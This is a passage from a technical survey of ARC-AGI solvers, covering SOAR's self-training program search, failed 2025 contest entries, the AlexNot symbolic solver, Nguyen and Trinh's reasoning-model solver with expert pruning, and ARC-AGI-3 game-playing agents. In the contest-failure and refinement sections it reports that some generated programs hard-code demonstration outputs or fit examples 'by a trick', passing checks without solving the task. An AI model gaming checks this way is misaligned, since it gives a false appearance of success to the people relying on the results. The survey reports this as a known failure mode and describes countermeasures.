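These systems leave the language model unchanged however many programs it writes. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) describes SOAR, a system that also trains the model between rounds of search. SOAR uses models with downloadable weights. For each task, the model writes 3,000 programs and then makes 3,000 revisions, mostly of the programs that look most promising. SOAR trains the model on a selection of these attempts and starts the search again.

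Most of the attempts are wrong, but SOAR can still use them through a method called hindsight relabelling. Suppose the model tries to solve the two-by-two puzzle with a program that only mirrors the grid. That program correctly solves a different puzzle, in which every output is the mirror image of its input. SOAR runs the program, replaces the true outputs with the program's own, and adds the new puzzle and its solution to the training data.

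The table gives the percentage of ARC-AGI-1's 400 public evaluation tasks solved by three of the five models:

| Model size (weights) | One program | 6,000 fresh programs | 3,000 fresh programs and 3,000 revisions | The same search after SOAR's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.00% | 5.63% | 14.25% | 36.25% |
| 32 billion | 1.50% | 12.88% | 25.25% | 44.38% |
| 123 billion | 2.50% | 19.75% | 26.25% | 45.50% |

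Training more than doubled the smallest model's score, partly by using other models' attempts. The model scored 19.9% after training on its own attempts and 33.0% after training on attempts from all five models, most of them larger. Two rounds of training on the evaluation tasks' demonstrations added the last 3 points, a small gain compared with the 26 points that test-time training gave the ARChitects.

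Relabelling also added little. Pourcel and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter model on the training tasks. Training it only on programs that had solved their task raised its score from 29.3% to 34.7%, while training it on the best mixture of relabelled programs raised the score to 36.5%.

In its best-known result, SOAR solved 52% of tasks by combining the programs of all five models, 30,000 per task, and choosing answers by vote. Chollet and colleagues' report on the 2025 contest mistakenly describes this as an improvement of up to 52%. SOAR needs no internet connection, but it needs far more computing than the contest allows. Barbadillo estimates that a 7-billion-weight model can write only about 512 programs per task on the contest machines.

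### What went wrong in the contest

Ronan McGovern, of Trelis, and Hemens spent about three months trying to extend SOAR to ARC-AGI-2. Their best score on the semi-private set was 1.67%, equivalent to two tasks out of 120. They got it with SOAR's own 14-billion-weight model, compressed to run faster and allowed 64 programs and 32 revisions per task. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* gives several reasons for the failure.

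The most basic problem was a shortage of correct programs to learn from. The pair spent thousands of dollars on commercial models, including GPT-5, to collect solutions for training, but got fully correct programs for only 8 of the 120 public evaluation tasks. A small model trained on this collection saw hardly any examples as hard as the test.

This shortage also made test-time training much less useful. A direct predictor can train on a new task's demonstrations immediately, but a program writer needs correct programs to train on, and the contest doesn't provide them. The solver has to search for them, and if it finds them, it can submit their answers without any further training. Trelis concludes that when time is short, it is nearly always better spent on writing more programs than on training.

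A program could also pass the demonstrations without implementing the puzzle's rule. Roughly 5% to 20% of the programs had the demonstration outputs written into them, sometimes with a line that matched each input to the output to print. Such programs reproduce every demonstration but usually fail on the test. SOAR had filtered out obvious cases, but many were hard to recognise, so Hemens built a small classifier to reduce their weight in the vote.

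The pair also wondered whether Python was the wrong language for puzzles with irregular shapes. Hemens wrote a program for one evaluation task by hand and found it much harder than solving the puzzle on screen. But Pang's system, which also wrote Python, scored in the high 20s on ARC-AGI-2, so the language can't explain a score below 2%.

Barbadillo expected that the first system to solve ARC would write programs and learn from its failures during the contest. In an encouraging toy experiment, a model first learned to write code for drawings with up to five elements. With hindsight relabelling at test time, it then learned to reproduce drawings with more than 100.

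For real puzzles, Barbadillo used the program-writing model from the Cornell team behind BARC. With 512 programs per task, it solved about 22% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks but only 0.8% of the ARC-AGI-2 ones, which is one task. Barbadillo then tested learning during the search on ARC-AGI-1:

| How the solver used its 512 programs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| All at once, no training | 23.3% |
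| One round of training, after 256 programs | 26.0% |
| Three rounds of training, one after every 128 programs | 28.3% |

Trelis found test-time training a waste of time, while Barbadillo found that it helped, but they measured different things. Barbadillo compared results with and without training for the same number of programs, not counting the time training took. Trelis asked whether that time would have been better spent trying more programs.

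The program writer solved none of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Barbadillo came fifth in the 2025 contest, scoring 6.53%, with a different solver, the ARChitects' 2024 direct predictor with minor changes to make it train on each task separately. That solver had scored 11.94% on the public leaderboard in April. Barbadillo attributes the program writer's failure mainly to a model that was too weak and a search that produced independent guesses instead of building on earlier ones. Reinforcement learning raised the model's ARC-AGI-1 score from about 22% to 27%, but in every long training run the model eventually began producing repetition or gibberish.

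### A search with no neural network

Case and Danger's 2026 solver, AlexNot, returns to searching without a neural network. It uses evolutionary search to look for the program that describes a task most compactly, following the same principle as CompressARC. Hand-written pattern-matchers based on Core Knowledge guide the search. The solver produces a readable program, along with a range of less likely alternatives.

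AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks (13.33%). It took 30 seconds of processor time per task, at a cost of $0.000035. Case and Danger compare its score with the third-best private score of 2025, 12.64%. The comparison favors AlexNot, because anyone designing a solver by hand can read the public tasks. Even so, the result is surprisingly good for a method most of the field had abandoned. Wind's program scored 1.6% on the semi-private set.

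AlexNot finishes all 240 contest tasks in under five minutes, which leaves almost the full 12 hours for another solver. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC's winning 2025 entry and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. They take this result as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together than alone.

NVARC probably solves most of the puzzles that AlexNot can solve. NVARC's released model averaged 28.96% by itself when Nguyen and Trinh ran it on the same leaderboard. If AlexNot solved a different 13.33% of those tasks, a perfect combination would score about 42%. The real gain from combining them was less than 3 points, or about three tasks.

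The small gain may have other causes. AlexNot may do worse on hidden tasks than on public ones. The two solvers also share two guesses per test input, so an answer from AlexNot can replace a correct second guess from NVARC. Since NVARC's score can vary by about 2 points between runs, some or all of the gain may be luck. A list of the tasks each solver gets right would show how much their solved tasks overlap.

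### Does refinement drive progress?

Chollet and colleagues call the refinement loop the central theme of 2025. They define it as any process that uses feedback to improve a program or a model step by step. Berman's and Pang's systems are clear examples, but the definition also covers test-time training and small networks such as the Tiny Recursive Model. A reasoning model's long chain of thought counts too, because the model can detect and correct its mistakes. A survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), repeats the organisers' slogan that "refinement is intelligence" and stretches the idea to include NVARC's production of training puzzles and voting among candidate answers.

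The thesis is hard to test when defined this broadly. Almost all machine learning improves a model step by step with feedback, and a vote among finished answers doesn't improve any of them. It is easier to test the narrower claim that a solver does better by revising its failed programs than by spending the same amount of computation on new ones.

The ARC-AGI-1 results mostly support revising programs over only writing new ones. Greenblatt's 3,000 corrections were as effective as about 95,000 new programs. In SOAR, replacing half of the new programs with revisions raised every model's score and more than doubled the smallest model's. Revision also did better in Berman's test, but by only three tasks.

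Under contest conditions, revising programs worked no better than writing new ones. On ARC-AGI-2, Trelis never got better results from revisions than from the same number of new programs. Barbadillo compared 128 independent programs with 64 programs followed by revisions of the best eight, and found no significant difference. After special training in revising programs, the model improved only from 16.3% to 17.8%.

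Moghe and Chin's experiment may help explain why the results differ. They used DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, on ARC-AGI-1 without training it on ARC. Five copies of the model studied the demonstrations and wrote down possible patterns. Five others read these notes, and each wrote a Python program, which it could revise once if the program got at least half of the demonstrations right. This system solved 57.5% of the public evaluation tasks. Removing the revision step lowered the score by only 0.75 points.

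When the notes contained the wrong idea, revising the program could not fix it. The model often identified its program as failing but kept adjusting the same rule, sometimes until the program fitted the demonstrations by a trick that failed on the test. Moghe and Chin therefore let the model start a new round of exploration instead, with a list of the ideas it had already ruled out. The score rose by 9.75 points to 67.25%, and the cost rose from $0.25 to $0.62 per task. Spending the extra money on more explorers at the start might also have raised the score, since going from two to five had done so, but Moghe and Chin did not test more than five.

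Revision thus seems to work well when the first attempt has the right idea but a small error, as many of GPT-4o's programs probably did. If the idea is wrong, the feedback is more useful as a reason to try a different one. The small models in the 2025 contest rarely produced the right idea for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, so there was little to refine. Grok 4 did so more often, and Berman and Pang could build on those attempts.

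Chollet and colleagues partly agree, writing that a refinement loop around a commercial model still depends on the model having adequate knowledge of the kind of task. The loop doesn't explain why the model's first proposals are good, so a better score after refinement doesn't show whether the model works out new rules or recognises familiar ones.

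## The 2026 solvers that reached and passed the target

Offline solvers ended the 2025 contest far below its 85% target, whether they predicted grids or wrote programs. Four teams passed the target in the 2026 contest, whose results the ARC Prize Foundation announced on 4 December. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*, Yi-Chia Chen, entering as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2, and Tufa Labs came second.

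The news accounts don't explain how the winning programs work. Nguyen and Trinh give the most detailed description of a 2026 solver. Their best run scored 56.67% on the semi-private set. They fitted large reasoning models into the contest's limits and recorded how each step changed the score.

### Four teams above 85%

A score of 91.25% is equivalent to solving 109.5 of the 120 private tasks, and the target is equivalent to solving 102. The contest's published description refers to an average over all test outputs, but Nguyen and Trinh found that their scores fit an average over tasks. Every score was a multiple of 1/720, as expected if the 120 tasks count equally and each has one, two or three test inputs. Halves and thirds of a task can both be counted in sixths, and 120 tasks contain 720 sixths. Chen's score, 657/720, also fits this pattern.

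ARC Prize's *Results*, the Foundation's list of model test scores, gives 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and 93.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Chen's solver, running on four modest graphics cards, came within five points of the best commercial model's score. The comparison is approximate because the Foundation tests commercial models on the semi-private set.

Faisal confirms that all the winning solutions are open source and run offline, as the rules require, but names only two of the four teams. Faisal doesn't say which language models the winners used, if any, how they trained them or how they chose their answers, and credits the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which could describe nearly every solver in the contest's history. A shorter report, EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), adds only that Chen received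 the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. This section therefore can't document the designs of the four solvers, and Nguyen and Trinh's much lower score can't substitute for them.

Nguyen and Trinh had no private scores for their runs, so all their contest results are from the semi-private set. The Foundation matched the two sets in difficulty, but contest entries have tended to do worse on the private one. In 2025, NVARC scored about 4 points lower on the private set than on the semi-private one, and the ARChitects scored about 5 points lower. One likely reason is that teams see their semi-private scores during the season and keep the versions that do well, some of them by luck.

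Matched sets can give different scores for other reasons too. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) reports that a solver built on commercial models scored 76.11% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private set. Land attributes the gap partly to the new tasks and partly to the test conditions, since the model's tools were disabled and OpenAI's service had failures during the test. A semi-private score of 56.67% might therefore correspond to a private score a few points lower.

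### 62,000 tokens for each test input

NVARC avoided long chains of thought in 2025 because they were too slow for the contest. Nguyen and Trinh tried them with Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model with 27 billion weights, which often generates tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers.

They sped it up by storing numbers in fewer bits and by having the model guess three tokens ahead, then check the guesses together. On the contest's four L4 cards it generated about 490 tokens per second. The public evaluation set has 172 test inputs in 120 tasks, or 1.43 per task, which gives an estimate for the 240 hidden tasks:

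```
490 tokens per second × 43,200 seconds  = about 21 million tokens
240 tasks × 1.43 test inputs per task   = about 340 test inputs
21 million tokens ÷ 340 test inputs     = about 62,000 tokens per input
```

With two guesses allowed, the solver would ideally make two attempts at each input. In a test with a limit of 64,000 thinking tokens, the model used about 54,000 tokens per attempt. At that rate, one attempt at every hidden input would take about 18 million tokens, leaving 3 million for second attempts.

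A lower limit would save tokens, but it would also interrupt the model before it had finished thinking. When an attempt reaches the limit, the software ends the thinking and makes the model answer at once. The table shows how often the untrained base model was right on the public evaluation inputs, with two attempts at each:

| Length of thinking, in tokens | Attempts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,000 | 4 | 2 |
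| 16,000 to 24,000 | 14 | 12 (86%) |
| 24,000 to 32,000 | 27 | 21 (78%) |
| 32,000 to 48,000 | 66 | 40 (61%) |
| 48,000 to 56,000 | 41 | 24 (59%) |
| 56,000 to 64,000 | 24 | 10 (42%) |
| Stopped at the limit | 168 | 14 (8%) |

Nearly half the attempts reached the limit. They used more than half of all the tokens and produced only 14 of the 123 correct answers. Some would have failed anyway, because harder puzzles take longer. But a limit of 32,000 tokens would have cut off 74 attempts that finished correctly.

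A token limit that is too high lowers the contest score even more. With no restriction on total time, one attempt of up to 88,000 tokens and another of up to 64,000 scored 53.33% on the public tasks. When Nguyen and Trinh allowed two attempts of up to 88,000 tokens in a twelve-hour run, the semi-private score was 18.89%, because many inputs received no answer.

The model also had a fault unrelated to reasoning. While listing the rows of a grid in its thoughts, it sometimes produced the marker that ends its turn, and the software returned an empty answer. On ten tasks the model was known to be able to solve, this happened in 11 of 26 attempts at the lowest thinking setting. Blocking the marker until the model finished thinking raised the number of solved inputs from 5 to 8 out of 13.

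### Training on the model's own correct reasoning

Nguyen and Trinh next tried to improve the model by training it on its own successes. The method, rejection sampling, works like this:

1. The base model attempts every test input in the ARC-AGI-2 training set twice, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. The software compares each answer with the known output and discards the wrong ones.
3. It also discards attempts that reached the token limit, went round in loops or contained phrases such as "best guess".
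4. It keeps the shortest remaining attempt for each input.
5. The model trains on these attempts, learning to reproduce both the reasoning and the answer.

The base model solved 959 of the 1,076 training inputs. Nguyen and Trinh added correct attempts at some of the public evaluation tasks and ended up with 1,036 examples containing 17 million tokens of reasoning. Training an adapter on them took seven hours on one large graphics card.

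A correct final grid doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. A language model later checked all 1,144 attempts from this round and the next, and found 16 with problems such as contradictions or an unjustified rule. Nguyen and Trinh removed those 16 attempts from their later training sets.

The training made little measurable difference. With one attempt and a limit of 64,000 tokens, the trained model solved 63 of the 172 public inputs and the base model solved 57. Two other runs of the base model solved 59 and 64, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trained model's reasoning was almost exactly as long as the base model's.

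For 90 of these inputs, the training data included a correct solution with complete reasoning. Both models solved 46 of the 90, so even training on the same puzzles produced no visible gain. One explanation is that the examples contained only reasoning the base model could already produce. The training was also light, with each example shown once.

Other training data made the model worse. Nguyen and Trinh trained one version on 37,201 answer grids without the reasoning, and it scored 2.08% on the semi-private set. Direct prediction had worked for NVARC, but unlike this version, NVARC's model was trained on millions of samples and then again on each task.

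Another version was trained on explanations of puzzle rules, placed where the model's thinking would normally go. It solved 9 of 172 inputs, compared with 37 for the model trained on its own reasoning. It began 149 of its attempts with "Solution summary", and all 149 were wrong. The explanations came from someone who already knew the rule, so they left out the exploration needed to find it. Nguyen and Trinh suspect that the model learned to state a rule without looking for one, though this version's training also differed in other ways.

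Nguyen and Trinh also collected reasoning from other companies' models. They gave one of these models the correct answer as a hint and told it never to mention the hint. It solved 8 of 16 previously unsolved inputs, but all eight solutions mentioned the hint. They then stopped giving hints and moved the real test pairs into the demonstrations, using one of the original demonstrations as the question. The prompt then contained every known answer except the one the model had to find.

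The final training set included 452 of these borrowed solutions and many more of the model's own. The new model scored 29.03% on the semi-private set, while the earlier model scored 44.03% with identical software. The borrowed reasoning may have been too different from the model's own style. The new model also tended to use more tokens before it finished reasoning, so more of its attempts would have reached the contest's token limit. Nguyen and Trinh did not test either explanation.

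### A program after every answer

Qwen3.8-27B did not write any Python in 344 attempts at the public inputs, so Nguyen and Trinh's software prompts it, after each answer grid, to write the same transformation as a Python function. The software then runs the function on the demonstrations. If the function reproduces all of them correctly, its output for the test input ranks above the grid the model wrote directly.

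In the program searches of Greenblatt and Berman, the model writes hundreds or thousands of candidate programs. Here the model has already used most of its tokens to work out an answer, and the program can check it with little extra compute. A model that understands the rule may still misplace a cell when it writes out a grid of several hundred digits, and the program can correct such copying errors because Python applies the rule exactly.

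In saved attempts by the base model, 98 of 344 programs reproduced every demonstration correctly, and 76 of those gave the right test output. Programs that passed this check were therefore much more reliable than the model's average answer, but over a fifth of them were still wrong. The first attempts scored 38.47%, and submitting the program's output as a second guess raised this to 48.47%.

The programs also helped the trained model when it had only one attempt of up to 32,000 tokens. With them, it solved the same 41 inputs as it did without them, plus nine more, for a total of 50. Writing the programs took 4.5% of the generated tokens.

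The contest runs show that a useful idea can fail on limited hardware. At first the software requested the program separately, so the model had to reprocess the puzzle and its own reasoning, about 55,000 tokens each time. This took 1.8 of the 12 hours, and the semi-private score fell from 26.81% to 21.39%. Nguyen and Trinh then had the model write the program as a continuation of its answer, which avoided the reprocessing. In a later version of the solver, adding programs this way raised the score from 33.61% to 37.22%.

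### From 26.81 to 44.03

Most of Qwen3.8-27B's improvement came with changes to the software around it. The table lists the main semi-private runs in order. Each limit is the maximum number of thinking tokens per attempt.

| Version | Semi-private score |
|---|---|
| Base model, two attempts of up to 64,000 tokens | 26.81% |
| Model trained on its own reasoning, two attempts of up to 32,000 | 28.19% |
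| Faster generation, with the limit enforced inside the software that runs the model | 33.61% |
| A program after each answer | 37.22% |
| More compressed weights, extra attempts at repair | 36.25% |
| First attempt of up to 48,000 tokens, second of up to 32,000 | 37.08% |
| First attempt of up to 56,000 tokens, started for every input before any second attempt | 44.03% |

The third row concerns attempts that reach their limit. Originally, the software stopped such an attempt and sent a new request for the answer, which made the model read everything again. Nguyen and Trinh changed the software to end the thinking and continue in the same request. In a test on 40 tasks, the new version completed 38% more attempts per hour but solved the same number of inputs, so the change saved time without improving the individual answers.

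The last row depends on careful scheduling. The solver works on up to 32 attempts at once, each at roughly 15 tokens per second, so an attempt of 56,000 tokens takes about an hour. It starts a first attempt at every input before starting any second attempts. For second attempts, it shuffles the demonstrations and limits each attempt to 32,000 tokens. Near the deadline, it lowers the limits further so that the model can finish the attempts it starts.

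Software changes that left the trained model unchanged added 15.84 of the 17.22 points gained in total. Most of the individual steps are less certain, because Nguyen and Trinh scored nearly all these versions only once. Their repeated runs of NVARC's model suggest that two single scores must differ by about 5.4 points to be convincingly different. Only two steps pass that threshold: the faster generation, which added 5.42 points, and the final schedule, which added 6.95 but changed several things at once.

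The model scored about 44.5% on the public tasks with one attempt of up to 64,000 tokens and one of up to 32,000, close to the 44.03% it scored on the hidden tasks in the contest. This match is weaker evidence that the result carries over to new tasks because the model had trained on some of the public ones, but it still scored 42.5% on a group of tasks left out of its training.

The Foundation had tested the base model on the same semi-private tasks without the twelve-hour limit, and the model scored 42.36%. The contest solver roughly matched that result under much tighter hardware limits. It scored 1.67 points higher, but that is a difference of only two tasks, too few to show that the contest version was better.

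It also doesn't show that the time limit no longer mattered. The base model solved 40 of the 120 public tasks when the Foundation tested it, and 52 when Nguyen and Trinh tested it after fixing the fault with the end-of-turn marker. They did not repeat the Foundation's test, so the cause of the gap is uncertain, but 42.36% may understate what the model could do with unlimited time. The trained model solved 99 of the 172 public inputs at least once when they gave it between 8 and 22 attempts at each, compared with about 72 when it had two attempts under a schedule like the contest's.

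The costs are harder to compare than the scores. The Foundation's test cost 45 cents per task at commercial prices. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the contest budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. But a contest run covers 240 tasks, which would lower the cost to about 21 cents each, close to the 20 cents that Chollet and colleagues report for the 2025 winner. By that measure, the contest solver reached the same score for about half the price.

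### A larger model with some of its parts removed

Nguyen and Trinh got their best score from a larger model in the same family, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It has 125 billion weights but uses only 6 billion for each token. Its layers contain 512 small sub-networks called experts, and a router chooses ten of them for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, keeps computation low, but the graphics cards still have to hold all the experts in memory because the router may choose any of them for the next token.

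The larger model benefited more from longer thinking. With a limit of 96,000 tokens, it solved an average of 26 of 82 difficult public inputs, while the 27-billion-weight model solved 13. The two models were equally accurate with a limit of 48,000.

But the larger model left little memory for generating answers. To avoid repeating calculations, a language model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written in memory called the key-value cache. The weights took up about 17 of the 22 gigabytes available on each card. The remaining space held a cache of 547,542 tokens, and a single attempt of 96,000 tokens needed almost a fifth of it. The solver could therefore run fewer than 20 attempts at once and generated about 340 tokens per second. Nguyen and Trinh estimated that at that rate, about 160 of the 340 hidden inputs would get no answer.

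They made room by removing experts. An obvious approach is to remove the ones the router uses least, but a rarely used expert may be essential when it is needed. A published method called REAP instead scores each expert by how much it contributes when the router does choose it:

S<sub>j</sub> = average of g<sub>j</sub>(x) × ‖f<sub>j</sub>(x)‖ over the tokens x sent to expert j

Here g<sub>j</sub>(x) is the weight the router gives the expert, and ‖f<sub>j</sub>(x)‖ is the size of the expert's output. Suppose one expert handles 1,000 tokens with an average contribution of 0.1, and another handles 10 tokens with an average contribution of 0.8. REAP would keep the second, even though the first would rank higher by how often the router uses it.

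Nguyen and Trinh used REAP lists that another developer had made from the model's activity on coding work. They compared these with their own lists on the 82 difficult inputs, running each version three times:

| Experts kept in each layer | How they chose them | Correct attempts out of 246 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | All of them | 78 |
| 384 | REAP | 87 |
| 288 | REAP | 66 |
| 288 | Most used on ARC puzzles | 58 |
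| 288 | REAP, with the experts least used on ARC replaced | 80 |

Removing a quarter of the experts caused no measurable loss. Removing almost half caused a loss unless the list of experts to keep combined both kinds of information. The model performed worst when the list was based only on expert use in ARC puzzles. It then tended to finish thinking early, perhaps because the list left out experts that sustain a long chain of thought.

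With the combined list, the model could still solve puzzles, but 91 of the 248 programs it wrote failed to run, mostly because of faulty indentation. Nguyen and Trinh had chosen which experts to keep based on puzzle-solving, and had removed many that the model used for writing Python. They restored eight experts per layer, most of them chosen for their role in writing code. In a controlled test, the share of programs that failed to run fell from 37.6% to 5.5%.

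The final version kept 296 experts per layer. This and more compact storage enlarged the cache to almost 2 million tokens, enough to run 56 attempts at once. Individual steps were hardly faster, so the gain came mainly from running more attempts in parallel.

These are the main semi-private results:

| Experts per layer | Main change | Semi-private score |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | First attempt of up to 96,000 tokens, second of up to 48,000 | 25.00% |
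| 384 | A quarter of the experts removed | 32.64% |
| 288 | More experts removed, a timeout fault fixed | 44.17% |
| 296 | Experts for code restored, clearer prompt, programs shared between a task's test inputs | 53.33% |
| 296 | A tool for checking programs | 54.44% and 55.28% |
| 296 | A lower token limit when using the tool | 56.67% |

The timeout fault makes it hard to tell how much removing experts helped. In the first two runs, the software stopped any attempt that lasted more than two hours and restarted it from the beginning. An attempt of 96,000 tokens took almost three hours, so the longest ones could never finish. The jump to 44.17% came from fixing this as well as from removing more experts.

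A simple change to the prompt also helped. Stating the size of each grid and putting every row on its own line added about 5 points in tests on public inputs. A reasoning model with 125 billion weights still benefited from a clearer layout, much as the ARChitects' model had benefited from having one token per cell.

The program-checking tool lets the model test its code before committing to an answer. The model submits a program, and the tool returns the result for each demonstration and the positions of any wrong cells. The model can check up to two programs. In a trial on the 172 public inputs, the first program passed on 87. The model tried again on 78 of the remaining inputs, and 25 of those second programs passed. The other 7 attempts had no tokens left for a second check.

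A success rate of about one in three suggests that detailed feedback helps this model revise its programs, but the effect on the final score was small. On 71 public inputs, the tool raised the share solved from 57.0% to 60.6%, and in a full twelve-hour trial its final lead was less than a point. Other programs and second attempts may already have caught many of the same errors. The best score, 56.67%, came from a single run and is only slightly higher than the two runs before it, so the lower token limit may have made no difference.

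### Better models or better engineering

The winning score on the private set rose by 67 points between 2025 and 2026. Nguyen and Trinh worked with both the 2025 winner's model and newer ones, so their results give some idea of where such a rise could come from. All the scores below are semi-private:

| Model | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC's 4-billion-weight model from the 2025 design | 28.96% | 33.06% |
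| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.81% | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 25.00% | 56.67% |

The newer models' initial scores were no higher than NVARC's, even with long thinking turned on. They were more capable, but the twelve hours ran out before this could improve their scores. NVARC's model already had a solver designed for the contest, and further work raised its average score by only about 4 points. Case and Danger gained no more than that by adding their symbolic solver to it.

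Contest engineering could raise scores much further with the newer models, because even the best scheduling of attempts can't get 44% from a model that rarely finds the rule. But a model that could score over 40% with plenty of time may score 20% if it leaves half the puzzles unanswered. Splitting the rise between the model and the engineering would be misleading, because each depended on the other.

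The scores in the table also aren't directly comparable. The engineering differed between models, the timeout fault affected the early Flash-Next score, and the later scores for the two Qwen models come from their best runs. Qwen's developers may also have trained the base models on puzzles similar to ARC's, so a better base model could have better reasoning, more familiarity with this kind of puzzle, or both.

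Base models improved quickly throughout 2026. In February, Land's solver held the highest verified semi-private score, 72.9%, at $38.99 per task. The ARC Prize Foundation recorded 78.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October and 81.7% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small in November. Both models reached these scores without a contest team's software. The Foundation listed Inkling 2 Small three days after contest entries were due, and an offline team can use a model only if its weights are public and fit on four L4 cards.

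If Chen or another winner started from a model that could already solve about 80% of the puzzles, most of the improvement since 2025 probably came from the base model. A team that started from a model like Qwen3.8-27B would have had to produce much more of the improvement itself. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs credited better base models for its progress in an earlier round on the interactive puzzles, but that progress was with a different solver and on a different test.

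The small network that Faisal mentions, which was trained from scratch, narrowly outscored even the improved version of NVARC's solver, so at least one 2026 result did not depend on a better language model.

More people were also working on contest engineering. Chollet and colleagues counted 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries in 2025. In 2026 there were 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries, although the 2026 totals include the separate contest for interactive puzzles. With so many attempts, somebody was more likely to find a good combination of model, training and schedule.

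Since the winners had to publish their code, researchers can test how much the solver and the model each contributed. They could run an older model in Chen's solver, and Chen's model in a simple solver with two attempts per input, on the same hidden tasks. The credit would belong mainly to the solver if the older model still scored well, and mainly to the model if the simple solver came close to 91%.

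## Interactive puzzles: agents that write and run code

Every task in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 comes with worked examples. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a set of small video games with no examples or instructions. The solver has to play to find out what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning. Program synthesis still works fairly well here. Several strong solvers write a game's rules as code and check the code against what they have seen, but they have to collect that evidence themselves, and wasted moves lower their score.

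### A game without instructions

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the solver receives the current frame and chooses one action, which may be a key press, an undo or a click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't matter.

In the public game ls20, the player moves around a map and has to bring a symbol to a matching object. The symbol must go through several transformations on the way (ARC Prize, 2025). Stepping on a switch changes an icon on the far side of the screen, and a player who doesn't notice the change may conclude that the switch does nothing. The first level is a tutorial, which random play wins once in 355 attempts. Later levels combine the game's mechanics.

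Unlike the older puzzles, a game lets the solver run experiments. The demonstrations in the two-by-two puzzle fit both the left-column rule and the intended one, and the solver could not ask for another example. In a game, it could move the coloured cell to the right and see what happens.

The scoring system, Relative Human Action Efficiency, puts a price on such experiments. The Foundation has ten members of the public try each game. For each level, the human baseline *h* is the number of actions taken by the upper-median player among those who finished, such as the third best of five. A solver that finishes the level in *a* actions gets

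level score = min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)

If the baseline is 10 actions, a solver that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* has the square outside the brackets, which would allow 132%, but the accompanying text gives 115% as the maximum.) Later levels count for more: in a game with six levels the weights run from 1 to 6, so a solver that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a solver can think and run code without lowering its score. This favours solvers that work things out before they act.

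A score of 100% is well above ordinary human play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

There are 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55 each. The ARC-AGI-2 sets match in difficulty, but here the Foundation made the hidden games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, so a high public score is weak evidence of how a solver will do on the hidden games.

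### The Duck

Tufa Labs won a small preview contest in 2025 with a solver that used a four-layer network to predict which actions would change the screen, then tried those actions. The solver didn't work out any rules explicitly. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

The lab's next solver, The Duck, won the Foundation's milestone prize in June 2026 with a quite different method. It uses Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, and treats each game as a programming problem. The model works in a live Python session, where code runs as soon as the model writes it and variables keep their values. ARC Prize's description amounts to this loop:

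```
repeat:
    put the current frame into Python variables
    the model reasons and writes some code
    run the code, which may examine the frame or take an action
    show the model the result
    if the conversation is too long, delete the oldest messages
```

The model can switch as needed between viewing the board as a picture, viewing it as rows of characters, and zooming in on one region with a tool that separates the objects. Deleting old messages lets it play for as long as time allows, but it loses access to what it saw early in the game unless it has stored that information.

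Tufa Labs tried giving the model more hand-made tools and found that they made its performance worse. Similarly, the third-place solver could generate several candidate actions and choose between them, but its best run had both features switched off.

Neither of the runners-up writes code. Reki, in second place, shows pictures of the board to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and asks for a short plan and the next one to four actions. All the milestone scores were close to zero. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) lists 1.21% for The Duck and 0.87% for Reki on the hidden contest games. The two solvers also used different models, so a gap of a third of a percentage point is no evidence that writing code works better or worse than asking a model for actions directly.

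By December, Tufa Labs had reached 72.56% and won the ARC-AGI-3 contest, and it also came second on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal, who reports the result, doesn't explain what changed, and the Foundation describes only the June version. A jump from about 1% to 73% is too large to credit to The Duck's original design. The lab had attributed its earlier progress to better base models and to showing the model the board as an image, and stronger open models came out over the summer.

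Banwait's own solver, Sarbloh, gives some idea of how much software can matter under the same contest limits of nine hours on one graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory. An early version, adapted from another team's software, scored at most 0.27%. It restarted levels more than 350 times across ten games and never finished one. The final version, which runs on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, scored 16.53%. Banwait describes this as almost 14 times The Duck's score, but Flash-Next is a much larger model than the one The Duck used in June, so the difference reflects both a better model and better software.

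### Searching the whole history

A single frame has 4,096 cells. If each cell takes one token, a model with room for 175,000 tokens can hold at most 42 frames. A game may take hundreds of moves, so the Duck drops earlier material from the model's context.

Alexis Fox and co-authors took a different approach and won first place in the contest's paper track, which drew 708 submissions. According to Faisal, their method keeps a full record of the game so far, which the model can search by writing code. Fox had already built a harness on this idea with three colleagues at Duke University, and the Foundation tested it before the benchmark's launch. That harness keeps the history outside the model's context, and the model writes Python to retrieve or transform the parts it needs.

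In ls20, for example, a model that wants to know what changes the icon could write something like this:

```
for turn in history:
    if the icon changed on this turn:
        print(turn number, player's position, action)
```

The result might be three short lines, all showing the player on the same cell. To find this pattern by reading the frames, the model would have to keep dozens of them in its context and compare them cell by cell.

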